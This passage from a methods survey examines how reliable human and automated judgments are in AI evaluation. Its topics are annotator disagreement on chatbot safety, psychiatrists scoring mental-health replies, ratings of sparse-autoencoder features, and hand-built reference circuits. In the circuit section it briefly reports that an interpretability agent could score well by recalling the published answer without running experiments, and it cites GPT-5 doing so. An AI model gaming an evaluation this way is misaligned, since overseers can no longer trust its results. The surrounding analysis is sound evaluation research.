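Which group appears to agree most also depends on the measure. In DICES-350, a chance-corrected coefficient shows significantly more agreement among Latine annotators than among the others. White annotators rank first when agreement is measured instead as the average share of votes for the most popular answer. The study of 990 conversations found more agreement among annotators in the United States than among those in India, and more among women than among men. Its measure did not correct for chance, so a group that rarely marked anything unsafe would show high agreement for that reason alone.

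In one example from Oesterling and colleagues, the user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replies kindly about the wonders of nature before asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Most millennials judged this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough, which most college-educated annotators called unsafe and most of those with less schooling called safe. The researchers found the rules behind these examples by searching many combinations of concepts in only 350 conversations, so some of the rules probably fit by luck. They warn against using group patterns to predict what any individual will say.

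### What fixed categories hid

The questions on a form limit what annotators can report. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studied what annotators added when they could also write comments. It used 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an image from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts that people designed to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Each of the 637 annotators saw about 50 pairs. They marked whether an image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. They commented 5,372 times, on about 17% of the pairs they rated.

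The comments describe problems that the form had no box for. Annotators mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that annotators had not marked as harmful. One annotator described red paint as "Scary without knowing it is paint". Distorted faces and bodies disturbed people even when the subject was innocent. Some objected that the image did not match the prompt, as when an ordinary request for secretaries produced sexualised women. A picture of a boy on the wrong side of a railing upset an annotator because the boy looked likely to fall.

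Annotators also consistently expected an image to harm others more than it harmed them, by an amount that varied between demographic groups. Annotators who see only the question "Is this harmful?" must decide whether to report harm to themselves or to others, so some of the disagreement in ordinary harm labels may come from people answering different questions.

The comments are an unbalanced sample of opinion because a third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 people wrote more than 20 each, which makes up at least 35% of the total. The comments are good evidence that some annotators perceive a kind of harm, but weak evidence of how many do.

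Wang and colleagues also argue that the comments express moral concerns, including a sense of purity or disgust that the guidelines leave out. They used GPT-4o to count these concerns and tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts labelled by trained annotators. Only 31% of the posts that GPT-4o marked as being about purity had that label, and it missed 80% of the posts that the annotators had labelled that way. The purity counts are therefore too unreliable to support conclusions, but the researchers' own reading of the comments doesn't depend on GPT-4o.

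### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

Hiring experts is a common remedy for noisy labels. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested how well it works in a field where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction or an eating disorder, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 replies without knowing which model had written them.

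The psychiatrists used a rubric with eight factors, each scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of every level. For severity of harm, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other replies. The design is crossed, with N = 360 and K = R = 3 for each factor.

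The table gives the ICC for a single rating, Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average score. The last column shows how many psychiatrists' scores one would have to average to reach a reliability of 0.8, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C | Psychiatrists needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 42 |
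| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 16 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 12 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 10 |

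The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Psychiatrist C's average was 1.69 points below A's. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. A considered it enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

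Jafari and colleagues describe the alpha of −0.203 as disagreement worse than chance, with one psychiatrist scoring high when others scored low. Alpha can be negative even when annotators don't hold opposite views about which replies are better. Suppose three annotators give every reply the same score, one always 2, one always 3 and one always 4. Their scores don't favour any reply, yet alpha with squared differences is −0.5, because the scores within each reply differ more than scores drawn at random from all the replies. The paper also notes that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases. The small positive ICC suggests that the three psychiatrists tended slightly to favour the same replies, and that most of the conflict was about how high to set the standard.

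The rubric may have made this conflict worse. Its level 2 for boundaries combines "no disclaimer" with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, and level 4 combines a clear statement of the chatbot's role with a recommendation of professional care. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement, because the psychiatrists hold different professional values. But asking separately whether a reply mentions being an AI and whether it recommends professional care might have produced near-perfect agreement on what each reply contained. The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether the missing reminder matters, but users of the data could have seen that this was the point of disagreement.

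### Suicide, self-harm and three clinical outlooks

The researchers also measured disagreement by how far the three scores for a reply typically lay from their average. This distance was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers call suicide and self-harm the areas of greatest disagreement, although the figure in their table for replies about hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602.

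The gap of 0.137 between suicide and ADHD has a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256. These two categories have 36 replies each and come from near the ends of a list of ten. The individual replies give stronger evidence. The six with the most disagreement all concern suicide or self-harm, as do seven of the top ten, although these two categories make up a fifth of the data. The average label is therefore least reliable for some of the replies where a mistake would matter most.

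Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes after the scoring suggested three outlooks. A put safety first and asked "could this hurt someone?" about each reply. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the user close the chat. C stressed that a reply suited to one culture may be wrong for another, and that the chatbot can't know how isolated the user is or what help is available.

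These outlooks fit the scores for boundaries and empathy well, but the paper's account of the harm scores conflicts with the published rubric. The paper describes C as seeing the most potential for harm because C's harm scores were the highest. Under the rubric, a higher score means *less* harm, so C's scores rate the replies as less harmful than the other two raters' scores do. Either C used the scale backwards, in which case some of the measured disagreement about harm is a clerical error, or the researchers misread it, in which case C's outlook is less unified than the paper suggests. The interviews can't show which happened, because people explaining past judgments may give reasons that did not guide them at the time.

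### Why a stable average is not a consensus

Across all eight factors together, the ICC of a single score is 0.269. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of 0.52, in line with the paper's own 0.525, and reaching 0.8 would take about 11 psychiatrists. These estimates are optimistic for most purposes, because pooling the factors counts differences between them as real differences between items, and all three psychiatrists gave higher scores for harm than for boundaries. The average of the eight separate ICCs is 0.21, and at that level reaching 0.8 would take about 15 psychiatrists.

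A reliability of 0.8 would mean that a second panel of the same size would give similar averages, but the members of either panel could still disagree with each other. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share C's standard for boundaries and give a certain reply a 2, and the other half share A's and give it a 4. A large panel will reliably average about 3 because the division of opinion is stable. In the rubric, a 3 means that a reply has a partial disclaimer but is still "mildly over-directive", and neither half thinks that of this reply. If a developer trains a chatbot to raise that average, the result will depend on how many psychiatrists of each kind happened to join the panel, and nobody will have decided whether chatbots should remind users that they are AI.

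The formula also treats the three psychiatrists as typical of those who would join a larger panel, but three people are too few to estimate reliably how much psychiatrists differ. If psychiatrists' average scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from three of them has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The paper's interval for the pooled ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, omits this uncertainty because it reflects only the choice of replies.

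The study also can't show how common each outlook is. Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, and A, B and C also differ in specialty, years of experience and personal strictness, so the effects of these differences can't be separated. The researchers chose them partly for their diversity, so three psychiatrists picked at random might agree more. All three trained in the United States. None scored the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual inconsistency. By contrast, the physicians who checked HealthBench's judge differed little in strictness. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The result does show that certification, a shared rubric and 90 minutes of joint practice don't guarantee agreement, so a benchmark that relies on a few experts needs to measure how much they agree.

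## Human ratings of model features and the automated scores that replaced them

Interpretability researchers ask annotators whether some part of a model has a meaning a person can state. Many single neurons, the obvious parts to examine, respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

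To find parts with clearer meanings, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's neurons. An SAE approximates a list of neuron activations, x, as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d belongs to one feature, f is how active that feature currently is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises active features, so only a few features are active at any time. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One feature responds to DNA sequences and another to Hebrew text. But training doesn't require features to make sense to people, so somebody has to check whether they do.

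### How a person rates a feature

The annotator sees passages that activate the feature, with the activating words highlighted, and usually a list of words that the feature makes the model more likely to write next. The annotator proposes a meaning for the feature, then rates how well it fits this evidence. In many studies, the annotator answers "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature is interpretable. Bricken and colleagues used a longer form scored out of 14.

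| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the annotator in the stated meaning? | 0–3 |
| How well do the most strongly activating words fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the words that the feature promotes fit it? | 0–3 |
| How specific is the meaning? | 0–3 |

A feature can get an extra point if some of its promoted words don't fit but have clearly weaker effects than the ones that do. A feature with full marks for its promoted words can't get this point, so the maximum stays at 14.

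The choice of passages affects the rating, because many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one when the annotator sees just the strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each feature's range of activity into 11 equal intervals, sampled passages from all of them, and scored each interval separately against the stated meaning.

### The founding studies

The studies from 2023 and 2024 that set the pattern for rating SAE features used very few people. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author, who had helped write the scoring form, blindly scored all 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 means the annotator could not even guess at a meaning. Another annotator would probably also find a gap, because this one is so wide. The 12 itself is less certain, since a stricter annotator might have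 given an 8.

Comparisons between types of SAE need more precision, because the differences are much smaller. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that determines which features are active separately from how active they are. To test whether its features were at least as interpretable as those of a standard SAE, the researchers had five annotators rate 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B and seven rate 192 from Gemma-7B. The annotators saw the features in random order and without their source, except that a technical problem forced the researchers to present one group of Gemma features separately.

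Each feature got one rating, counted as 0 for "No", 1 for "Maybe" and 2 for "Yes". Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% interval of 0 to 0.26. If gated features were no more interpretable, a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time (p = 0.060). For the two models separately, the intervals were −0.07 to 0.33 and −0.04 to 0.29. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated features were at least comparable but could not say that they were better.

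A follow-up study compared gated SAEs with two other types, TopK and JumpReLU, using 81 SAEs. Five annotators each rated one feature from every SAE, giving 405 ratings, each of a different feature. The three types got similar ratings. With 135 ratings per type, the share of "Yes" answers for one type has a 95% margin of error of about eight points, so the study could easily have missed a five-point difference.

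*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reported the percentage of interpretable features for each of 14 SAEs. Two authors inspected 30 random features from each SAE together and agreed on a verdict. They set a high bar, looking for a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples and in random weaker ones. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the percentage ranged from 60% to 97%.

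Kissane and colleagues also published exact 95% intervals, which are wide because each percentage is based on only 30 features. For a result of 80%, the interval runs from 61.4% to 92.3%. The layer at 60% is clearly different from the layers at 97%, but not from a layer at 80%, since the interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 43 points. These intervals account only for uncertainty from which features were sampled. A stricter pair of annotators could have lowered all 14 percentages.

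| Study | Annotators (R) | Features rated (N) | Ratings per feature (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 1 | 162, including neurons | 1 for each sampled interval |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | 5 | 150 | 1 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gemma-7B | 7 | 192 | 1 |
| Follow-up with three types of SAE | 5 | 405 | 1 |
| Kissane and colleagues | 2, working together | 420 | 1 joint verdict |

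In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described each feature and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8. Features that belonged to circuits, the sets of components behind a particular behaviour, averaged 62.3 on one task and 81.5 on another. According to the paper, the selection of annotators certainly influenced the results, and a truly random sample of people would probably vary more. The 52.8 average isn't comparable to the 80% from GPT-2 Small, because the models, scales and people all differ.

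### What one rating per feature leaves unknown

One rating in the gated SAE study can be split into five parts:

rating = *t* + *s* + *a* + *f* + *e*

Here *t* is the effect of the SAE's type, *s* is the effect of its location in the model, *a* is the annotator's general strictness, *f* is the clarity of the individual feature, and *e* is the annotator's particular reaction to that feature, including momentary noise.

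Rajamanoharan and colleagues paired each gated feature with a standard one from the same place in the same model, and the same annotator rated both. Subtracting one rating from the other removes *s* and *a*, so it doesn't matter if one annotator says "Yes" twice as often as another. This leaves the difference in *t*, which the study was meant to measure, plus differences in *f* and *e*, which average out over many pairs. The study had 75 pairs for Pythia and 96 for Gemma. The width of the published interval implies that the difference within a pair had a standard deviation of about one point on the two-point scale. With that much noise, a study would need about 390 pairs, more than twice as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.13.

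No two people rated the same feature, so the ratings can't separate *f* from *e*. The data would look the same whether some features are clear and others are not, and any annotator would give the same ratings, or all the features are equally vague and the ratings reflect who happened to see which one. The ratings also can't be used to calculate any of the agreement coefficients, or the share of features that would keep their label with another annotator. An annotator's average over 30 random features gives a rough idea of how strict that person is, but it doesn't show whether strict and lenient annotators would rank the features in the same order.

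Pairing also does not remove the bias of annotators who favor one type of SAE, for example because its features are narrower and so easier to name. The study had at most 12 annotators, and its interval treats the 171 pairs as independent, so it does not account for how the result might differ with other annotators.

One rating per feature is still a sensible design for comparing averages, because a fixed number of ratings gives more precise averages when spread over many features than when repeated on a few. But having two people separately rate even a small subset, such as 40 features, would have given a first estimate of agreement between raters with little extra work.

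Some experiments on vision models showed each unit (a neuron or similar part) to 30 people. If 60% of them can make sense of a unit, that share has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so researchers can distinguish a unit that nearly everyone understands from one that divides people. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.3, the average of 30 ratings would have a reliability of 0.93 under the Spearman-Brown formula.

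Other vision researchers now avoid asking people about features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measure how well SAE features match concepts that people have already labelled in images. They test the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, where the matching feature should change. They found that SAEs of moderate size were the most interpretable and that very large ones could do worse. This method needs no new annotators, but it inherits any errors in the existing labels and cannot match a feature to a concept that nobody labelled.

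### How a language model produces the score

People can rate only a small fraction of the features in a large SAE. The largest SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* has 131,072 features, and the paper's annotator rated 162 features and neurons. The follow-up comparing three types of SAE collected 405 human ratings, along with automated scores for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. The automated scores showed small differences between the types that the human ratings did not. The much larger sample may have made smaller differences detectable, or the automated score may measure something different.

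An autointerpretability score tests whether a description of a feature, written by a language model, predicts when the feature is active. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, adapted from a method for neurons, the process went as follows:

1. Anthropic's model Claude 2 saw 49 short passages with the feature's activity on each token (a word or piece of a word), from 0 to 9. They included strong, weak and random examples, and ten in which the feature's favourite tokens appeared in other contexts.
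2. Claude wrote a short explanation of what activates the feature.
3. In a new conversation, Claude saw only the explanation and 60 fresh passages, and predicted the feature's activity on each token.
4. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predictions and the real activity, over about 540 tokens. A perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

This method, called simulation scoring, needs a number for every token, so researchers developed simpler tests. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four scores, all of which start from a written explanation.

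| Score | The language model's task | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the feature is | Correlation with its real activity |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature | Success at separating them from random passages (0.5 is chance) |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature | Success at separating correct from incorrect marks (0.5 is chance) |
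| Purity | Rate how clearly each passage expresses the stated meaning | Whether the feature is most active on passages that express it |

In a detection test with 10 activating passages, 10 random passages and yes-or-no answers, the score is the share of correct answers, so 13 correct answers give a score of 0.65. An explanation such as "legal text" may be enough for this test even if the feature responds only to the word "hereby". Fuzzing is meant to catch such explanations because the model must also identify which token activates the feature.

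All four scores replace the annotator's opinion with a test against the feature's real activity. They measure how well one language model can use another's description. A person may find the same description obvious, misleading or too vague to use, and only a comparison with people can show how often that happens.

### Checks against two or three people

Recent papers that use automated scores sometimes compare them with human ratings, usually on a small sample. For *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators rated the interpretability of 100 random features from 1 to 5. On most features they differed by less than two points, which the paper describes as a high degree of alignment. This is a weak test on a five-point scale, because two scores picked at random from 1 to 5 would be that close 52% of the time, and two picked at random from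 3 to 5 would be that close 78% of the time. The paper calls the results indicative, not definitive.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three annotators and 30 features. Each annotator made 450 predictions, 15 per feature, and 97.3% of them matched those of GPT-5-mini, with a correlation of 0.74. The 15 predictions for each feature are not independent tests, because a confusing explanation would spoil several at once.

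*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model write, and how the two are connected. For instance, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote affectionate words such as "cute". A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores the description of the connection from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 is a pass. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 features without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings.

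The table gives approximate 95% intervals for these checks, based on the numbers of features. The interval for Jin and colleagues assumes that they calculated the correlation across the 30 features.

| Comparison | Features | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, automated score and one annotator, correlation | 40 | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| The same, with the other annotator | 40 | 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.88 |
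| The two annotators with each other, correlation | 40 | 0.87 | 0.75 to 0.93 |
| Automated score and one annotator, same pass or fail | 40 | 95.0% | 83% to 99% |
| The same, with the other annotator | 40 | 92.5% | 80% to 98% |
| Jin and colleagues, people and GPT-5-mini, correlation | 30 | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.87 |

Checks of this size can show that an automated score is not useless, since all the intervals for correlations are far above zero, but they can't show that it is as good as another annotator. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the automated score agreed slightly less well with each annotator than the annotators agreed with each other, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Forty features are also too few to establish that a scoring method with a correlation of 0.8 is better than one with 0.7. Rare failures are easy to miss too. If a score is badly wrong on 5% of features,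 a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing none of those features.

The choice of features may also have inflated the agreement. Liu and colleagues used a stratified sample, fixing how many features came from each of several groups. If those groups were based on the scores, the sample would contain more clearly good and clearly bad descriptions than usual, and these are easy to agree on. In the main experiment, which used a larger set of features, a second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, made the same pass-or-fail decision as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only 80.4% of them. Either DeepSeek's judgments are closer to people's than to GPT-5.6-Sol's, or the 40 features were easier to judge than the rest.

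The intervals in the table again don't include the uncertainty from the choice of annotators. Liu and colleagues' two annotators are both specialists and agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.84, but engineers who have to act on a description may understand it differently. The check also covers only the score for the connection between a feature's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't validate simulation, detection or fuzzing.

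### The same feature, scored again

Automated scores have another weakness, which has nothing to do with people. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly while changing one step of the process at a time. They used SAEs from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with between 100 and 267 features in each experiment, and varied four things:

- **Corpus.** The passages came from one of four collections: the Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia, or computer code.
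- **Draw.** Each of five runs took ten passages at random from the 100 that most activated the feature, and wrote and scored a new explanation.
- **Explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation.
- **Paraphrase.** A language model reworded the explanation three times without changing its meaning.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers calculated an ICC for each change. Here, the ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and they regard values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the figure for Pythia and then for Apertus.

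| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation has little effect on simulation and detection scores, but a new random draw of passages changes them almost completely. For feature 2208 in Pythia, the five draws led to nearly identical explanations, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking only whether the explanations were similar would not have revealed the variation in simulation scores.

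A low ICC across corpora is not always a fault, because a feature for legal language may rarely activate on computer code. But the scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which contain similar kinds of text.

The instability affects any list of the "most interpretable" features. Two random lists of ten from about 240 features would share 0.4 features on average. The top-ten lists for simulation, detection and purity overlapped about that much or less when only the draw changed. Changing only the wording had much less effect on the simulation and detection lists on Apertus, which still shared about nine features out of ten. Researchers who use the top features from a single run to study or steer a model may therefore be choosing largely at random.

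### How much the type of SAE matters

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE on each model and estimated how much each choice contributes to the variance in scores. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounts for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7% according to the main text, but a table in the appendix gives 50% and 2%. In both versions, the steps of the scoring process contribute far more than the type of SAE, for all four scores on both models. The percentages in the table add up to about 100 with no share for differences between individual features, so they cover only the variance from the five sources that the researchers changed.

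The scores may still be good at comparing types of SAE, despite the small share for type. The three types may be about equally interpretable, as the human ratings of gated and other SAEs suggested. A comparison of types also averages over hundreds of features, so noise in the individual scores mostly cancels. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two averages of 250 features has a standard error of only 0.02.

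Over the five draws on Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. The paper describes average scores as stable under most conditions, and the detection averages did stay between 0.61 and 0.63. But with 239 features, independent random draws should have moved the simulation average by only about 0.02, so something must have affected all the features in a run together. The paper attributes the variation to the passages used for scoring but does not explain why they would shift every feature in the same direction.

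This common shift resembles an annotator's strictness. It would ruin comparisons of scores between papers, which van der Ben and colleagues mainly warn against. It would cancel out if a researcher scored both SAEs in the same run and the shift affected them equally, but nobody can be sure that it affects them equally until its cause is known.

The shift also explains the negative ICCs for simulation on Pythia, which the paper describes as less consistent than chance, because the one-way ICC counts a shift common to all features as error. With the shift removed, the published averages and standard deviations imply an ICC of about 0.1, which is still very poor. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ranking individual features reliably would require averaging roughly 30 draws.

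Some of the instability may be specific to this version of the tests, and longer tests might give much steadier scores. The paper describes its simulation score as using a prediction for every token, but its printed prompt asks for one number per text. With one number for each of 20 texts, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.2 when the true value is low, whereas Bricken and colleagues used about 540 tokens. If detection uses 20 passages, chance variation in the 20 answers could account for the whole spread between features within a draw. Average fuzzing scores on Pythia were between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so the scoring model could barely do the task and the features had little room to differ.

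The researchers recommend repeating the scoring over several draws before comparing SAEs. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top lists have less than twice the overlap expected by chance. They also ask authors to report the corpus, how many passages were used and how they were selected, the number of draws, and the explaining model. They used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and they don't claim the same percentages would hold elsewhere.

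### Unstable scores and divided annotators

None of the variance that van der Ben and colleagues measured comes from disagreement between people. Averaging over more passages or runs would reduce it, but people could still reject the result. Bricken and colleagues found an example when they shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Its features had a higher median automated score than those of the real model. Many of them responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature", which made their activity trivial to predict. The human annotator preferred the real model's features, partly because the rating form also gave points for sensible effects on the model's output.

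Two annotators who look at the same passages can agree on a meaning that other passages would rule out, as with BERT's neuron 221. To separate the effect of the passages from that of the annotators, a study could have two people rate the same features twice, with newly sampled passages each time. If their ratings changed with the passages, each feature would need more examples. If the annotators disagreed regardless of the passages, each feature would need more annotators.

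## Reference circuits and human-marked explanations

Interpretability researchers also check their explanations against human answers. They compare an explanation of a whole behaviour with a circuit that a research team has worked out by hand. They usually compare an explanation of a single decision about a text with the words that annotators mark as the reason for a label.

### One team's circuit as the answer key

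In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

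GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. The five researchers, all at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, altered the model's internal activity, watched how its answers changed, and identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. For example, "name-mover" heads copy a name to the place where the model writes its answer, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the repeated name, John. The team tested the circuit for faithfulness (the circuit alone does the task about as well as the whole model), completeness (it omits nothing the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing unnecessary). The results supported the circuit, but the team acknowledged that they also revealed gaps in the explanation.

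Other researchers have since written programs that search for circuits automatically. They can test a program by running it on GPT-2 small and comparing its output with the published circuit. Suppose a program returns 30 heads, and 20 of them are among the 26 in the published circuit. It has found 77% of the published heads, and 67% of the heads it returned count as correct. The Jaccard index combines the two measures by dividing the 20 shared heads by the 36 distinct heads across both sets, which gives 0.56.

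These scores are accurate only if the team made no mistakes. If the team missed four heads that also contribute to the behaviour, a program that finds all 30 loses marks for those four, while a program that misses the same four gets full marks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) call human-curated circuits "expensive and possibly unreliable" as evidence.

Five authors produced the IOI circuit together, so it reflects one team's judgment, and a second team might well reach a different one. To test a head, researchers replace its activity with activity from another sentence of their choosing. Sheng and Fu (2026) point out in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that a sentence with the two names swapped and a sentence with a different structure can make different heads look necessary. Still, anyone can test a circuit by experiment, so one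 team's circuit is a less arbitrary reference than one person's opinion about harm.

The answer key is also public, so an AI agent built on a language model could score well on the IOI circuit by recalling the literature, without running any experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists "the canonical heads reported for GPT-2-small" for this task, though the model credits the discovery to the wrong organisation.

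### When the score prefers a worse circuit

Researchers can avoid the human key by scoring a circuit on faithfulness alone. They replace the signals from everything outside the circuit with activity from another prompt (resampling), average activity, or zeros, and measure how much the model's output changes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., October 2026) tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. The paper defined the better circuit as the one that more often gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts when signals from outside the circuit are replaced with activity from other prompts.

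The study used four published circuits as references and ran four automatic methods. The table shows how often each reference circuit matched the full model, next to the average for the best automatic method. For Greater-Than, the table shows the share of correct completions instead.

| Behaviour | Authors of the reference | Size of the reference | Reference | Best method's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
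| Naming the indirect object (IOI) | 5 | 963 connections | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Choosing a later year (Greater-Than) | 3 | 235 connections | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Completing Python documentation (Docstring) | 2 | 24 connections | 34.0% | 37.2% |
| Completing an acronym | 3 | 8 heads | 87.7% | 85.5% |

The human circuit for Docstring matches the model only about a third of the time, and three of the four automatic methods did slightly better on average. A benchmark that scored these methods by overlap with the human circuit would penalise any difference from it, including improvements. The way Geng and colleagues ran the circuit may partly explain the low figure, but the IOI circuit did very well under the same procedure.

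The four references and some of the methods they are used to test come from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Only 12 people wrote the references, and one of them, Alexandre Variengien, worked on both IOI and Greater-Than. Two others, Arthur Conmy (IOI) and Stefan Heimersheim (Docstring), also helped develop ACDC, one of the automatic methods.

Faithfulness often ranked the worse of two circuits higher. With resampling, it did so in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which automatic method had found the circuits. Most of these errors were small. The higher-ranked circuit matched the model less often by an average of one or two percentage points. Each IOI circuit's match rate comes from 300 answers, so one answer changes it by a third of a point, and two equally good circuits would often appear in the "wrong" order by chance.

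A separate experiment gives a better idea of how often serious errors occur. Geng and colleagues swapped some of each reference's parts for others and compared the resulting circuits in 50,535 pairs. With resampling, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 5.7% of pairs, but the loss was five points or more in only 0.7%. With zeros, the loss was that large in 21% of pairs.

Some worse circuits even outscored a reference known to be correct. Ten of the tasks used artificial models whose mechanism the designers fixed in advance. On one of them, with zeros as the replacement, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one. These worse circuits matched the model 61 points less often on average. With resampling, the average loss in such comparisons was at most 0.34 points on each of the ten tasks, so the large failures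 depend on an unusually crude replacement.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. They selected 100 errors that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, which reversed the wrong preference in 96 cases. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough, although the search tried up to ten combinations at each level. The researchers acknowledge that the restored signals may also have supplied information the circuits could not compute. Their standard for a better circuit has a similar weakness, since it also involves replacing outside signals, and a circuit can give the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

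### The same search on slightly different data

A method can only be scored reliably against a reference if it returns roughly the same circuit each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for a family of fast methods that estimate each connection's importance. They ran the search on 100 random resamples of the prompts and compared the resulting circuits. The average Jaccard index was 0.561, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would have about 72 in common.

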